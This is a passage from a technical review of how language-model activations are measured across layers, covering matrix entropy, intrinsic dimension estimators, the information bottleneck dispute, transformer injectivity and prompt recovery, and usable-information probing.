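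The theorem supports only the claim that matrix entropy must be low where the first token's activation has a far larger norm than the others. The further claim that the middle layers preserve high-level content in a few dominant directions and discard redundant details doesn't follow. It is also hard to reconcile with the first token's nearly constant activation, because the dominant direction can't preserve a prompt's content if it is almost the same for every prompt.

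Shi and colleagues' study of where massive activations begin mostly fits the proposed phases. In each of ten models, they found an abrupt jump at a single early layer, which ranged from layer 2 to layer 7. But the boundary between phases depends on what counts as the beginning. Shi and colleagues place the jump at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues could prevent the drop in entropy in the closely related Llama 3 8B by changing the first layer. The activation may grow in steps, with the two results reflecting different steps. Shi and colleagues also saw massive activations on the first token again in the last two layers, where the account predicts that the lengths of the tokens' activations become more similar.

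### Which layers do best on tasks

The main evidence that compression is useful comes from comparing how well layers perform on different tasks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues reran Skean and colleagues' 32 embedding tasks on larger models. The best layers were between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network and scored 10 to 20% higher than early and late layers.

With the logit lens, next-token prediction instead kept improving until the last layer, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed mostly flat until around the middle layers and then rose. The tuned lens gave similar results for multiple-choice questions in three models.

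Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that embedding tasks benefit from compression and that producing text requires the later expansion. Embedding performance does peak in the compressed phase, but that phase covers about two thirds of the network, so the overlap is weak evidence. The peak could also occur because the last layers specialise in predicting the next token.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues reached a different result in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested whether activations reflect the meaning of a sentence or only its words. One test sentence describes a motorcycle parked inside a building. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the wording, and a distractor replaces "inside" with "outside". A layer passes if its activations for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to its activations for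 the distractor.

In the pretrained Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, success with averaged activations often dipped around the middle of the network. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped at intermediate depths. These layers are at or just after the lowest point of matrix entropy. Meaning separated clearly from wording only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the most compressed layer does not produce the best embeddings.

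This is evidence against treating low entropy as a sign of good embeddings, but it doesn't show that low entropy makes embeddings worse. In one embedding model, where every token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, matrix entropy stayed roughly constant with depth, but quality showed a similar dip.

For the ordinary language models, the first token's massive activation may also affect the embeddings directly. Rizwan and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a text, so one massive activation can dominate the average. When they used only the last token, success on the wording test mostly levelled off at these depths instead of falling. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though, because a probe that identifies a token from its own activation also did worst around the middle of the network.

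The results may disagree with those of the earlier papers because the models and tasks were different. Repeating both sets of tasks without the first token would show how much each result depends on that token.

### Models with a narrow middle

In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer whose layers narrow until about three quarters of the way through the network and then widen again. A narrow layer reads and changes only some of the residual stream's coordinates, and the rest bypass it.

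At 2 billion parameters, the narrow-middle model predicted text slightly better than a standard model of the same size, with a loss of 2.726 compared with 2.751. The standard model's normalised matrix entropy dropped almost to zero in the middle layers, but the narrow-middle model's did not, so good next-token prediction evidently does not require such a deep drop.

Wu and colleagues interpret the higher entropy as more even use of the model's capacity. Under the theorem, the entropy could also be higher because the first token's activation is less extreme in the new design. Their measurement also includes the coordinates that skip the narrow layers, which can keep the entropy high even though those layers don't use them. To test whether the narrow layers use their space more evenly, one could compare the two models with all activations rescaled to the same length, and with only the coordinates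 that each layer reads.

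## Intrinsic dimension: counting local degrees of freedom

Matrix entropy and effective rank count straight directions across a whole cloud of activations. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally, even if it is curved. A circle has an effective rank of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single angle gives the position of any point on it. Nobody knows the equivalent coordinates for a model's activations, so researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between points.

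### Two neighbours

The most common estimator, TwoNN (two nearest neighbours), uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It relies on how volume grows with radius. Doubling the radius doubles the length of an interval, quadruples the area of a disc and multiplies the volume of a d-dimensional ball by 2^d.

Suppose the points lie scattered at random with constant density, at least as far out as the second neighbour. Draw a ball around one point that just reaches its second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside, so the chance that it lies within a smaller ball of radius r₂/μ is that ball's share of the volume, μ^(−d). This gives

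P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d), for μ of at least 1

which is a Pareto law. In one dimension, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In 20 dimensions this happens to about one point in a million, and the median ratio is only 1.035.

The chance that log(r₂/r₁) exceeds t is then e^(−dt), an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The estimate is therefore

d = 1 / (mean of log(r₂/r₁))

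Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, derive the same formula by maximum likelihood. A mean log ratio of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20, and a mean of 0.04 gives 25, so high estimates depend on very small differences in distance.

Shifting the whole cloud or multiplying every activation by the same number leaves these ratios unchanged. Centring therefore has no effect here, although it can reverse a comparison of matrix entropies. Rescaling each activation to the same length does change the ratios, because it alters the relative distances between points.

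### Noise and the choice of scale

The nearest neighbours are often so close that the distances to them mostly reflect noise. Suppose points lie 0.01 apart along a line, and noise moves each one by about 0.1 in a random direction. TwoNN then estimates the dimension of the noise, whereas an estimate from neighbours 5 units away would be about 1, the dimension of the line. On a curved cloud, neighbours that are too far away also cause errors, because the cloud may bend or change density within that distance.

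GRIDE (generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator) lets researchers choose the scale. It compares the distance to neighbour k with the distance to neighbour 2k. The ball that reaches neighbour 2k has 2k − 1 points scattered inside it, and the share of its volume that lies closer than neighbour k is (r_k / r_2k)^d. This share follows a beta distribution with a mean of one half. Converting it into a distribution for the ratio μ = r_2k / r_k gives

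f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k, k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1))

where B is the beta function. GRIDE searches for the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. With k = 1, the formula reduces to the Pareto law of TwoNN.

Researchers usually try several scales and look for a range in which the estimate hardly changes. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, did this by eye for each combination of model and text collection. For ordinary text they chose values of k between 16 and 128, and halving or doubling k changed their estimates very little.

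### How it differs from effective rank

Consider a closed curve whose point at angle t has the 20 coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on up to cos 10t and sin 10t. Over a full turn, every coordinate has the same sum of squares and the products of different coordinates cancel. The curve therefore extends equally in 20 directions, and its effective rank is 20. But t alone determines the point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, and TwoNN returns about 1 for a large random sample. (The sample does have to be random. With perfectly even spacing, each point's two nearest neighbours would be equally far away, and the estimate would be infinite.)

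The opposite case is a cloud with a standard deviation of 100 along one direction and 1 along each of 50 others. The long direction holds 99.5% of the total squared size, and the effective rank is 1.05, but describing a point exactly still takes 51 coordinates. In a sample of 10,000 points, most points differ from their nearest neighbours mainly in the 50 short directions, so TwoNN gives a high dimension. If GRIDE compares the 1,000th and 2,000th neighbours instead, the estimate is close to 1.

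Both measures are valid in these cases because effective rank weights each direction by its size, while intrinsic dimension depends on which directions separate a point from its neighbours at the chosen scale.

### A peak in the middle layers

Cheng and colleagues measured OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, in versions with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. All five have 32 layers and activations with 4,096 entries. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and kept the activation of each sequence's last token. They estimated the intrinsic dimension in batches of 10,000 and found values on the order of 10, hundreds of times smaller than 4,096.

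In four of the five models, the dimension rose steeply from around layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen by layer 20. OPT peaked later, at about layers 17 to 23. All five models had a second peak near the last layer, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo.

Two controls suggest that the main peak depends on what the model has learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each text collection before cutting it into sequences, the dimension stayed low in every layer. They also measured Pythia at several stages of training. The peak was absent at the start and grew higher and sharper as training went on.

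Cheng and colleagues then trained probes on each layer. Probes for sentence length and for the presence of particular words got worse at the start of the peak or shortly before it. Probes for detecting two swapped words, two clauses in the wrong order, or a randomly replaced noun or verb reached roughly their best accuracy within the peak. So did linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments. They conclude that the peak marks the model's first full analysis of syntax and meaning.

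OPT provides the best support for this conclusion, because its probes also reached their best accuracy later. If the peak and the probes shared a typical depth only by coincidence, there would be no reason for both to move. But this is one model, and probe accuracy generally stays high after the dimension falls, so a high dimension is not necessary for keeping the information, though it might accompany the process that extracts it. Cheng and colleagues did not intervene on the dimension, and they call for experiments that ablate layers or restrict the layers' dimension.

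They also compared which sequences are neighbours. Sequences that were nearest neighbours in the peak layers were often far apart in the first layer, but tended to be neighbours in the peak layers of other models too. This is evidence that the models organise text in similar ways at this stage. Measuring dimension alone could not have provided it, because two sets of activations can have the same dimension and completely different neighbours.

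The peak also tended to start earlier in models that predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between its starting depth and the average loss. This correlation uses 15 combinations of model and text collection, but only five models, so three of the 15 points reflect OPT's late peak.

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) found a similar rise and fall in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. The pattern was clearer in the output of the MLP blocks than in the residual stream. In most models, the peak was close to the layer where a readout through the unembedding matrix first gave a confident answer. They estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, GRIDE and an older maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) that uses more neighbours. All three assume constant density around each point, so their agreement doesn't rule out an error from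 this assumption.

### Why dimension can peak where matrix entropy dips

The peak overlaps with the compression valley, the middle layers where matrix entropy is low. Both results can hold in the same layers because they mostly come from different clouds. The valley appears when the cloud contains all the tokens of one prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues measured the peak on the last tokens of many prompts.

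Schulte and Rügamer calculated matrix entropy and intrinsic dimension for the last-token activations of 10,000 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The matrix entropy of the centred activations rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, closely following the GRIDE estimates of intrinsic dimension.

The choice of point cloud can't be the whole explanation, though. *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) used the tokens of single prompts and still found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the early to middle layers. One of the models it studied was Llama 3 8B, whose matrix entropy falls almost to zero.

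The first token's massive activation explains the difference here. It can bring the effective rank close to 1 on its own, but an intrinsic dimension estimate averages over points, and this is only one of them. It is not a near neighbour of any other point, and its own two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the log ratio of their distances is close to zero. In a prompt of 1,024 tokens, including it raises the TwoNN estimate by only about 0.1%.

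The same layer can therefore have very low matrix entropy and high intrinsic dimension. The high dimension fits the evidence that ordinary tokens are not strongly compressed in these layers, although intrinsic dimension doesn't measure how large their variation is.

### Local and global dimension

The estimate also depends on which words the cloud contains. In Qwen3-8B, a cloud of activations for nouns has a higher dimension than one for prepositions at nearly every layer. But prepositions had the higher dimension when Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, repeated the comparison with 25 different words of each kind and 400 examples of each word. The first comparison is therefore not good evidence that nouns have a richer geometry because their meanings are more varied.

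To find out why, Osman and colleagues built clouds of 10,000 activations, each from a passage ending in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. Activations of the same word usually lie close together, even when the contexts differ, so with few nouns and many examples of each, a point's neighbours are other examples of the same noun. The estimate then describes how context changes one word's activation. They call this the local regime. In the global regime, with many nouns and few examples of each, the neighbours have to be other nouns, so the estimate describes how the model arranges different words.

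The table shows what happens when GRIDE compares the 64th and 128th neighbours.

| Different nouns | Examples of each | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | can be the same noun | can be the same noun |
| 100 | 100 | can be the same noun | must be another noun |
| 2,500 | 4 | must be another noun | must be another noun |

With N points and a farther neighbour of rank k, the change begins at N/k different nouns (78 in this case), where the number of examples per noun equals k. Osman and colleagues found the change where this formula predicts it at all six scales they tried, in eight models, and also with the older MLE estimator. Estimates were much higher in the global regime. Adding nouns lowered the estimated dimension in the local regime but raised it in the global one, until it levelled off.

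This explains the reversal, because the original noun cloud contained more than 2,600 nouns with about four examples each, while the preposition cloud contained about 43 words with over 200 examples each. The original comparison was therefore largely between the global dimension of nouns and the local dimension of prepositions, whereas both estimates in the matched comparison were local.

The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of vocabulary. Clouds close to the change between regimes also had a second, sharper peak in the late layers. Osman and colleagues attribute this second peak to the method, because examples of the same word cluster less tightly in those layers. In the most varied clouds, the share of same-word neighbours fell from nearly 1 to between 0.2 and 0.4, so the estimate moved from the local to the global regime as depth increased.

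The late peaks that Cheng and colleagues reported could have the same cause. Their sequences ended in ordinary words, some very common and others rare, so at any scale some words would be close to the change. Repeating the measurement with a different final word for every sequence would test this.

### Shuffled text

Shuffling lowered the intrinsic dimension in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but raised it when Viswanathan and colleagues measured it across the tokens of a single prompt. They took the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts, split each sequence into between 4 and 1,024 blocks, and shuffled the blocks. The more blocks they used, the higher the text's peak intrinsic dimension became.

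To compare the two results directly, they also took a 20-token sequence from each of these texts and used only the last token of each, in the same model. Shuffling then made the peak less prominent, as Cheng and colleagues had found, so the choice of cloud alone can reverse the effect of shuffling.

The difference between the local and global regimes can't explain this by itself, because shuffling keeps the same words and so hardly changes how often each one appears in the cloud. It does change the context. After 20 words of real text, the last token's activation can reflect the topic, the grammar and what is likely to come next, and these vary between sequences in many ways. After 20 shuffled words, the model has much less to infer, so the activation probably depends more on the last word itself.

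Within one prompt, the tokens of a coherent text share a topic and often appear in similar phrases, so many of them have close neighbours in the cloud. Shuffling puts each token in an unrelated context and probably removes some of this shared structure. These explanations are plausible but still need a direct test, such as checking how often a token's nearest neighbours are the same word or come from a similar phrase, before and after shuffling.

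Shuffling also increased the average cosine similarity between the tokens of a prompt, even though their local dimension was higher. This is possible because a shared offset raises cosine similarities but leaves the distances between tokens unchanged.

A high intrinsic dimension is thus a sign of successful language processing in one cloud and of incoherent text in the other, so we can't interpret it without knowing how the cloud was formed.

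### How far off the estimates can be

Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and MLE by scattering 5,000 points evenly in balls of known, increasing dimension. Both estimators underestimated the dimension, and the error grew drastically as the true dimension rose.

The reason is that even a point's nearest neighbours are far away in many dimensions. From the centre of a 50-dimensional ball of radius 1, one has to go 0.84 of the way to the surface before expecting to find one of the 5,000 points. 99.5% of the points lie within 0.1 of the surface. Much of the space around them is outside the ball and empty, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than the estimator assumes. The problem is already noticeable at the dimensions that researchers report for language models. With 10,000 points in 20 dimensions, the corresponding distance from the centre is 0.63.

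Noise can instead make estimates too high. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, a study of symmetry in small neural networks, Adly (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 points from spheres of known dimension, placed in a 32-dimensional space with a little noise. The estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, including 18.7 for a one-dimensional set. Adly discarded all the dimension measurements in the study as unreliable.

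If the one-dimensional set was a circle of radius 1, its points were about 0.013 apart on average. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates would typically put two points 0.4 apart even if they started in the same place. TwoNN would then have measured mostly noise. GRIDE with more distant neighbours might have done better.

Together, the two errors can make very different clouds look alike, so similar dimension estimates don't establish that models of different sizes have the same number of degrees of freedom. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports that the activations of six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters occupy only 1 to 3% of the available dimensions. A dimension of about 20 in every model would fit this range, since 20 is 2.6% of the 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 1.3% of the 1,600 entries in the largest.

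But noise can raise the estimate for a one-dimensional cloud to almost 20, and having too few points can pull the estimate for a much higher-dimensional cloud down towards 20. Similar estimates are therefore weak evidence of similar dimensions. A better test would generate artificial clouds with known dimensions, such as 10, 20, 40 and 80, using the same number of points and a realistic amount of noise. If the estimator returned about 20 for several of them, it couldn't show that the models have the same dimension.

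### Whether the profile can be trusted

Schulte and Rügamer argue that even the shape of the curve across layers doesn't reflect the true dimension. Many researchers still trust the shape, though they accept that the absolute values are unreliable. The proof concerns Lipschitz functions, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. Such a function can lower the dimension, for example by flattening a sheet into a line, but it can't raise it. The operations in a transformer layer are Lipschitz as long as the activations are bounded. On this argument, the dimension can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer, yet the estimates rise.

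They add that language models have a finite vocabulary. The set of possible finite texts is therefore countable, and a countable set of points has dimension zero in every layer.

The profile can still reflect real changes in the geometry, even though these results rule out reading the estimates literally. The strict dimension describes a cloud at distances approaching zero, whereas the estimates use the distances between actual activations. Suppose a layer enlarges the 50 faint directions of the earlier example from a standard deviation of 0.0001 to 1. The strict dimension stays at 51, but the estimate rises from about 1 to a high value because directions that used to be negligible now separate neighbouring points.

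The Lipschitz argument also does not fully cover clouds of last tokens, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. If every sequence ends in the same word, all the last tokens enter the first layer as the same vector, a cloud of dimension 0. Attention can then spread them out in many directions. The dimension of the last tokens alone can therefore rise, even though the theorem limits the dimension of all the activations of a sequence taken together.

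Schulte and Rügamer also investigated why the estimates rise. Activations get longer from layer to layer, and the distances between neighbours grow with them. This growth raises the estimated dimension only if it lowers the ratio of far to near distances. Doubling distances of 10 and 11 leaves their ratio at 1.10, but adding 10 to both lowers it to 1.05, which roughly doubles the estimate. In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts. This could happen if each activation gained its own component in many new directions, as we would expect if the model were adding information about the context.

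They suggest interpreting the estimates as a measure of how evenly variance is spread over linear directions, because matrix entropy followed a very similar pattern. This interpretation may hold for the clouds they measured, but the curve with an effective rank of 20 and a dimension of 1 shows that the two measures can disagree.

If a higher local dimension always produces a higher estimate, even biased estimates rank the layers correctly and place the peak in the right layer. This requires every layer to have the same number of points, the same scale, similar noise and the same kind of neighbours. The height of the peak is less reliable, because underestimation is greatest at high values and flattens the peak. The contrast between ordinary and shuffled text across prompts is probably reliable too, because both point clouds had the same number of points, although Cheng and colleagues chose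 the scale separately for each.

### Dimension and prediction loss

Viswanathan and colleagues also compared the dimension of each prompt's tokens with the model's average loss on that prompt. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, prompts with higher loss tended to have a higher dimension, especially around the peak. They also compared their results for OPT-6.7B with earlier results for last tokens. In the table, ESS is another local estimator, and a positive correlation means a higher dimension goes with a higher loss.

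| What varies | Cloud | Estimator | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, in OPT-6.7B | tokens of one prompt | TwoNN | 0.69 |
| Prompts, in OPT-6.7B | tokens of one prompt | GRIDE, 4th and 8th neighbours | 0.73 |
| Text collections, in OPT-6.7B | last tokens | ESS | 0.51 |
| Text collections, in OPT-6.7B | last tokens | TwoNN | 0.13 |
| Models and text collections | last tokens | GRIDE, larger scale | −0.46 |

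The negative correlation, from Cheng and colleagues, has a p-value of 0.09, so it could well be due to chance. Even if it is real, it is compatible with the first two rows, because better models could have higher peaks across prompts while harder prompts have a higher dimension within one model.

Viswanathan and colleagues use the logits to suggest why intrinsic dimension and loss would be related. Suppose D tokens have independent random logits between 0 and 1, and all other tokens are impossible. The logits then have dimension D, and the average output entropy is close to log D. Since average output entropy is usually close to average loss, a higher dimension would go with a higher loss.

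This toy case assumes that the number of dimensions equals the number of candidate tokens, which needn't be true in a real model. Halving every logit, for instance, raises the output entropy but leaves the dimension unchanged. In Llama 3 8B, the correlation between the logarithm of the logits' dimension and the average output entropy was 0.43, which leaves more than four fifths of the variance unexplained.

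Repetition could also produce the correlation. A text full of repeated phrases is easy to predict, and its tokens closely resemble many others in the text, which may lower the dimension. Vocabulary alone can't fully explain differences in dimension, because shuffling raises the dimension without changing the tokens. But shuffling also breaks up repeated phrases, so comparing prompts with similar amounts of repetition would be a better control.

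The relation doesn't hold over training either. In Pythia, the dimension of a prompt's tokens rose for much of training, even as the model got better at predicting text, and fell only slightly after step 64,000. A low dimension may help identify prompts that a particular trained model predicts well, but it isn't a general sign of a good model.

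## Mutual information: what a layer keeps about its input

Matrix entropy and intrinsic dimension describe the shape of a cloud of activations. Neither measures how well an activation identifies the prompt it came from, which is what mutual information does. For a prompt X and an activation Z, it is

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

where H(X) is the Shannon entropy of the prompt and H(X | Z) is the entropy that remains, on average, once we know the activation. Suppose four prompts are equally likely, so H(X) is 2 bits. If a layer gives each prompt its own activation, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 bits. If two prompts share one activation and the other two share another, 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. The distances between the activations make no difference.

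Further computation can't add information about the prompt X. If a network computes activations Z₂ from activations Z₁ alone, then I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁), a result called the data processing inequality. In a transformer, the inequality applies to the activations of all tokens together, so the last token's activation can still gain information from earlier tokens through attention at each layer.

### The information bottleneck dispute

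In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) claimed that neural networks learn in two phases. First, a layer's mutual information with both the input and the correct output rises. Then, more slowly, the layer loses information about the input. They linked this compression to random fluctuations in training, and one hypothesis was that the compression explains why networks do well on new data.

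These networks are deterministic, so a layer loses information only if it gives two inputs exactly the same activation. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that for common non-linear functions, the mutual information is infinite if the input is continuous. If the input is discrete, it is a constant that doesn't depend on the weights, with negligible exceptions. The network in the original experiment had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true value was almost certainly 12 bits in every hidden layer throughout training.

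The measured values changed because the calculation divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and treated all outputs in a bin as the same. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, showed the effect of this binning on a single neuron. The neuron multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight w and applies tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

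If w is 0.01, every output falls into one of the two bins next to zero, and the binned information is 1 bit. If w is about 0.85, the outputs spread almost evenly over the 30 bins, and the information is 4.9 bits. If w is 100, about 99% of the outputs fall into the two outermost bins, and the information is about 1.15 bits. Weights tend to grow during training, so the binned information rises and then falls, even though each output still corresponds to exactly one input.

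Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks that use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unbounded. Networks with tanh compressed just as much when trained without random fluctuations as with them. Some networks also compressed without doing well on new data, or did well without compressing, so the proposed link between compression and learning doesn't hold in general.

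In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld and colleagues (2018) studied networks that add noise to their activations as they run, which makes the mutual information finite. According to *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), they traced compression to activations of the same class clustering together, and proved that binned estimates also measure clustering, which is a geometric property of the activations.

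Suppose 1,024 equally likely inputs belong to two classes of equal size. Early in training, each activation has a bin to itself, and the binned information is 10 bits. Later, the activations within each class lie so close together that each class occupies a single bin of its own, and the binned information is 1 bit. If all 1,024 activations are still distinct, the true mutual information is 10 bits both times. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) adds that if the bins are wider than the gap between the classes' clusters, even the information about the class seems to disappear.

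### Different prompts have different activations

A language model's prompts are discrete, so the mutual information between prompt and activation is at most the prompt's entropy, H(X). It equals H(X) if no two prompts share an activation. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that no two prompts share a last-token activation, with probability one over the random choice of initial weights.

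The result is surprising because some of a transformer's operations, such as normalisation, can map different vectors to the same output. But this loses information only if two actual prompts produce such vectors, and the proof shows that this has probability zero.

The proof uses the squared distance between the activations of two different prompts, as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, θ² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of hitting either exactly.

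One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is therefore enough. If the prompts differ before their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting by making an attention head attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the set of weights that merge at least one pair of them still has zero volume.

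The result still holds after any finite number of training steps, even though training could in principle move the weights into this set. This is because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but apart from negligible exceptions it can't flatten a region with volume into a set without any.

The theorem assumes smooth components, initial weights from a continuous distribution, and gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Its conclusion can fail if someone sets weights by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same input vector. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to other smooth training methods, but excludes clipped gradients and low-precision updates, which are both common.

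It also assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 entries, so with 16 bits per entry it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or 17 bits per token. Sequences of 4,000 tokens therefore outnumber the possible activations, and some sequences must share an activation. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, so this needn't affect ordinary text.

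### Collisions and recovered prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models, counting two activations as identical if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, extended each with every vocabulary token in turn, and again found no collisions. These are tiny samples of all possible prompts, but they suggest that the activations of ordinary prompts are clearly separated.

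Coarse rounding can remove this margin. Von Strauss rounded the activations of several Llama and Qwen models and found no collisions with 8 bits per entry. With 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in deeper layers. The rounding step depended on the largest entry in each layer, so at 4 bits any entry below about a fifteenth of that maximum became zero. A few outlier coordinates could therefore make most of the others round to zero, and a finer step for ordinary coordinates might have prevented many of the collisions.

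If activations identify a prompt, its text should be recoverable from them. Nikolaou and colleagues recover it with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the activations of every token at one layer. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces it. It then keeps that token fixed and searches for the second, continuing until it has the whole prompt. In GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order instead took more than an hour.

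In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), a different search method recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a larger search. Most of its errors involved common function words, whose input vectors have many close neighbours. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in the paper's comparison, so the errors came from the search rather than missing information.

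Both methods solve an easier problem than recovering a prompt from its last activation alone. They need an activation for every token, and at each step they only have to identify one token when the earlier ones are known. The theorem implies that the last activation determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that activation to future work.

These results confirm that a layer can have low matrix entropy without losing any information about the prompt. Matrix entropy falls almost to zero in the middle of Llama 3 8B, yet the middle layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B produced a distinct activation for each of the 100,000 prompts. But the same theorem implies that mutual information equals H(X) in every layer of almost every model, including untrained ones, so it is nearly useless for comparing layers or measuring the effects of training.

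### Information that a limited reader can extract

Information can be present and still be very hard to extract. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) give an example with a model's outputs. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a particular animal and then collected its continuations of number sequences. In theory, these outputs identify the instruction, because under mild conditions no other system prompt predicts them as well. Their search method found a prompt that named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, and the earlier method it builds on did so in 17. Seven other existing methods each failed in all 20 of their runs.

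Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version of mutual information that takes the reader's limits into account. Let V be the set of allowed readers, such as all linear classifiers. Each reader f takes an activation z and gives a probability f[z](y) to each possible value y of some property Y. The remaining uncertainty is that of the best allowed reader:

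H_V(Y | Z) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[z](y) over all readers f in V

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the readers don't receive the activation. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

If V contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, it measures how much of the information a linear classifier can read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that an activation can have high mutual information with a property but little usable information about it, if it encodes the property very non-linearly.

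The two can differ greatly, as a small example shows. Suppose four equally likely prompts have the activations in the second column, and let Y indicate whether the first entry is positive. A one-to-one scrambling then replaces the first entry with the product of both entries.

| Y | Original activation | Scrambled activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| 0 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
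| 0 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

A linear classifier can read Y from the original activations, so the activations have 1 bit of V-information about Y. After the scrambling, the prompts with Y = 1 lie at opposite corners of a square, and so do those with Y = 0. A linear classifier can then do no better than give both values a probability of 1/2 for every prompt, so the V-information is zero. The mutual information is still 1 bit, because multiplying the two scrambled entries restores the original first entry.

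The scrambling also leaves the cloud unchanged, because it only changes which prompt belongs to which of the four points. Matrix entropy, effective rank and intrinsic dimension therefore can't detect it.

A later MLP could undo the scrambling and raise the V-information from 0 to 1 bit. Mutual information can't increase this way, because of the data processing inequality, but Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage of their measure that V-information can. They compare the increase to decrypting a message, which adds no information in Shannon's sense but makes the content usable. This is a more helpful way to think about the layers of a language model, which can't add information about the prompt but can make the information easier to use.

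### Counting the effort of reading

V-information assumes that we can find the best probe in V. If V is large, this may take a lot of data, and the probe may memorise the labels, such as each word's part of speech. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the effort of finding a good probe in their measure. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. They count the bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, including those needed to convey the probe that predicts them.

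One version sends the probe explicitly. The two sides agree on a distribution α over the probe's weights before training, and training produces a distribution β. The code length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(y | z)

The first term is the cost of the probe, and the second is the cost of the labels given the probe. The second version, called online coding, avoids sending the probe. The sender transmits a first block of t labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

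L = t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y | z, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Suppose there are eight labels and two classes. The first two labels take 2 bits to encode. If the probe assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of the next two correct labels and 0.95 to each of the last four, those take 0.64 and 0.30 bits in total, respectively. All eight labels therefore take 2.94 bits instead of 8. A probe that needed more examples to learn the pattern would produce a longer code, even if it ended up equally accurate.

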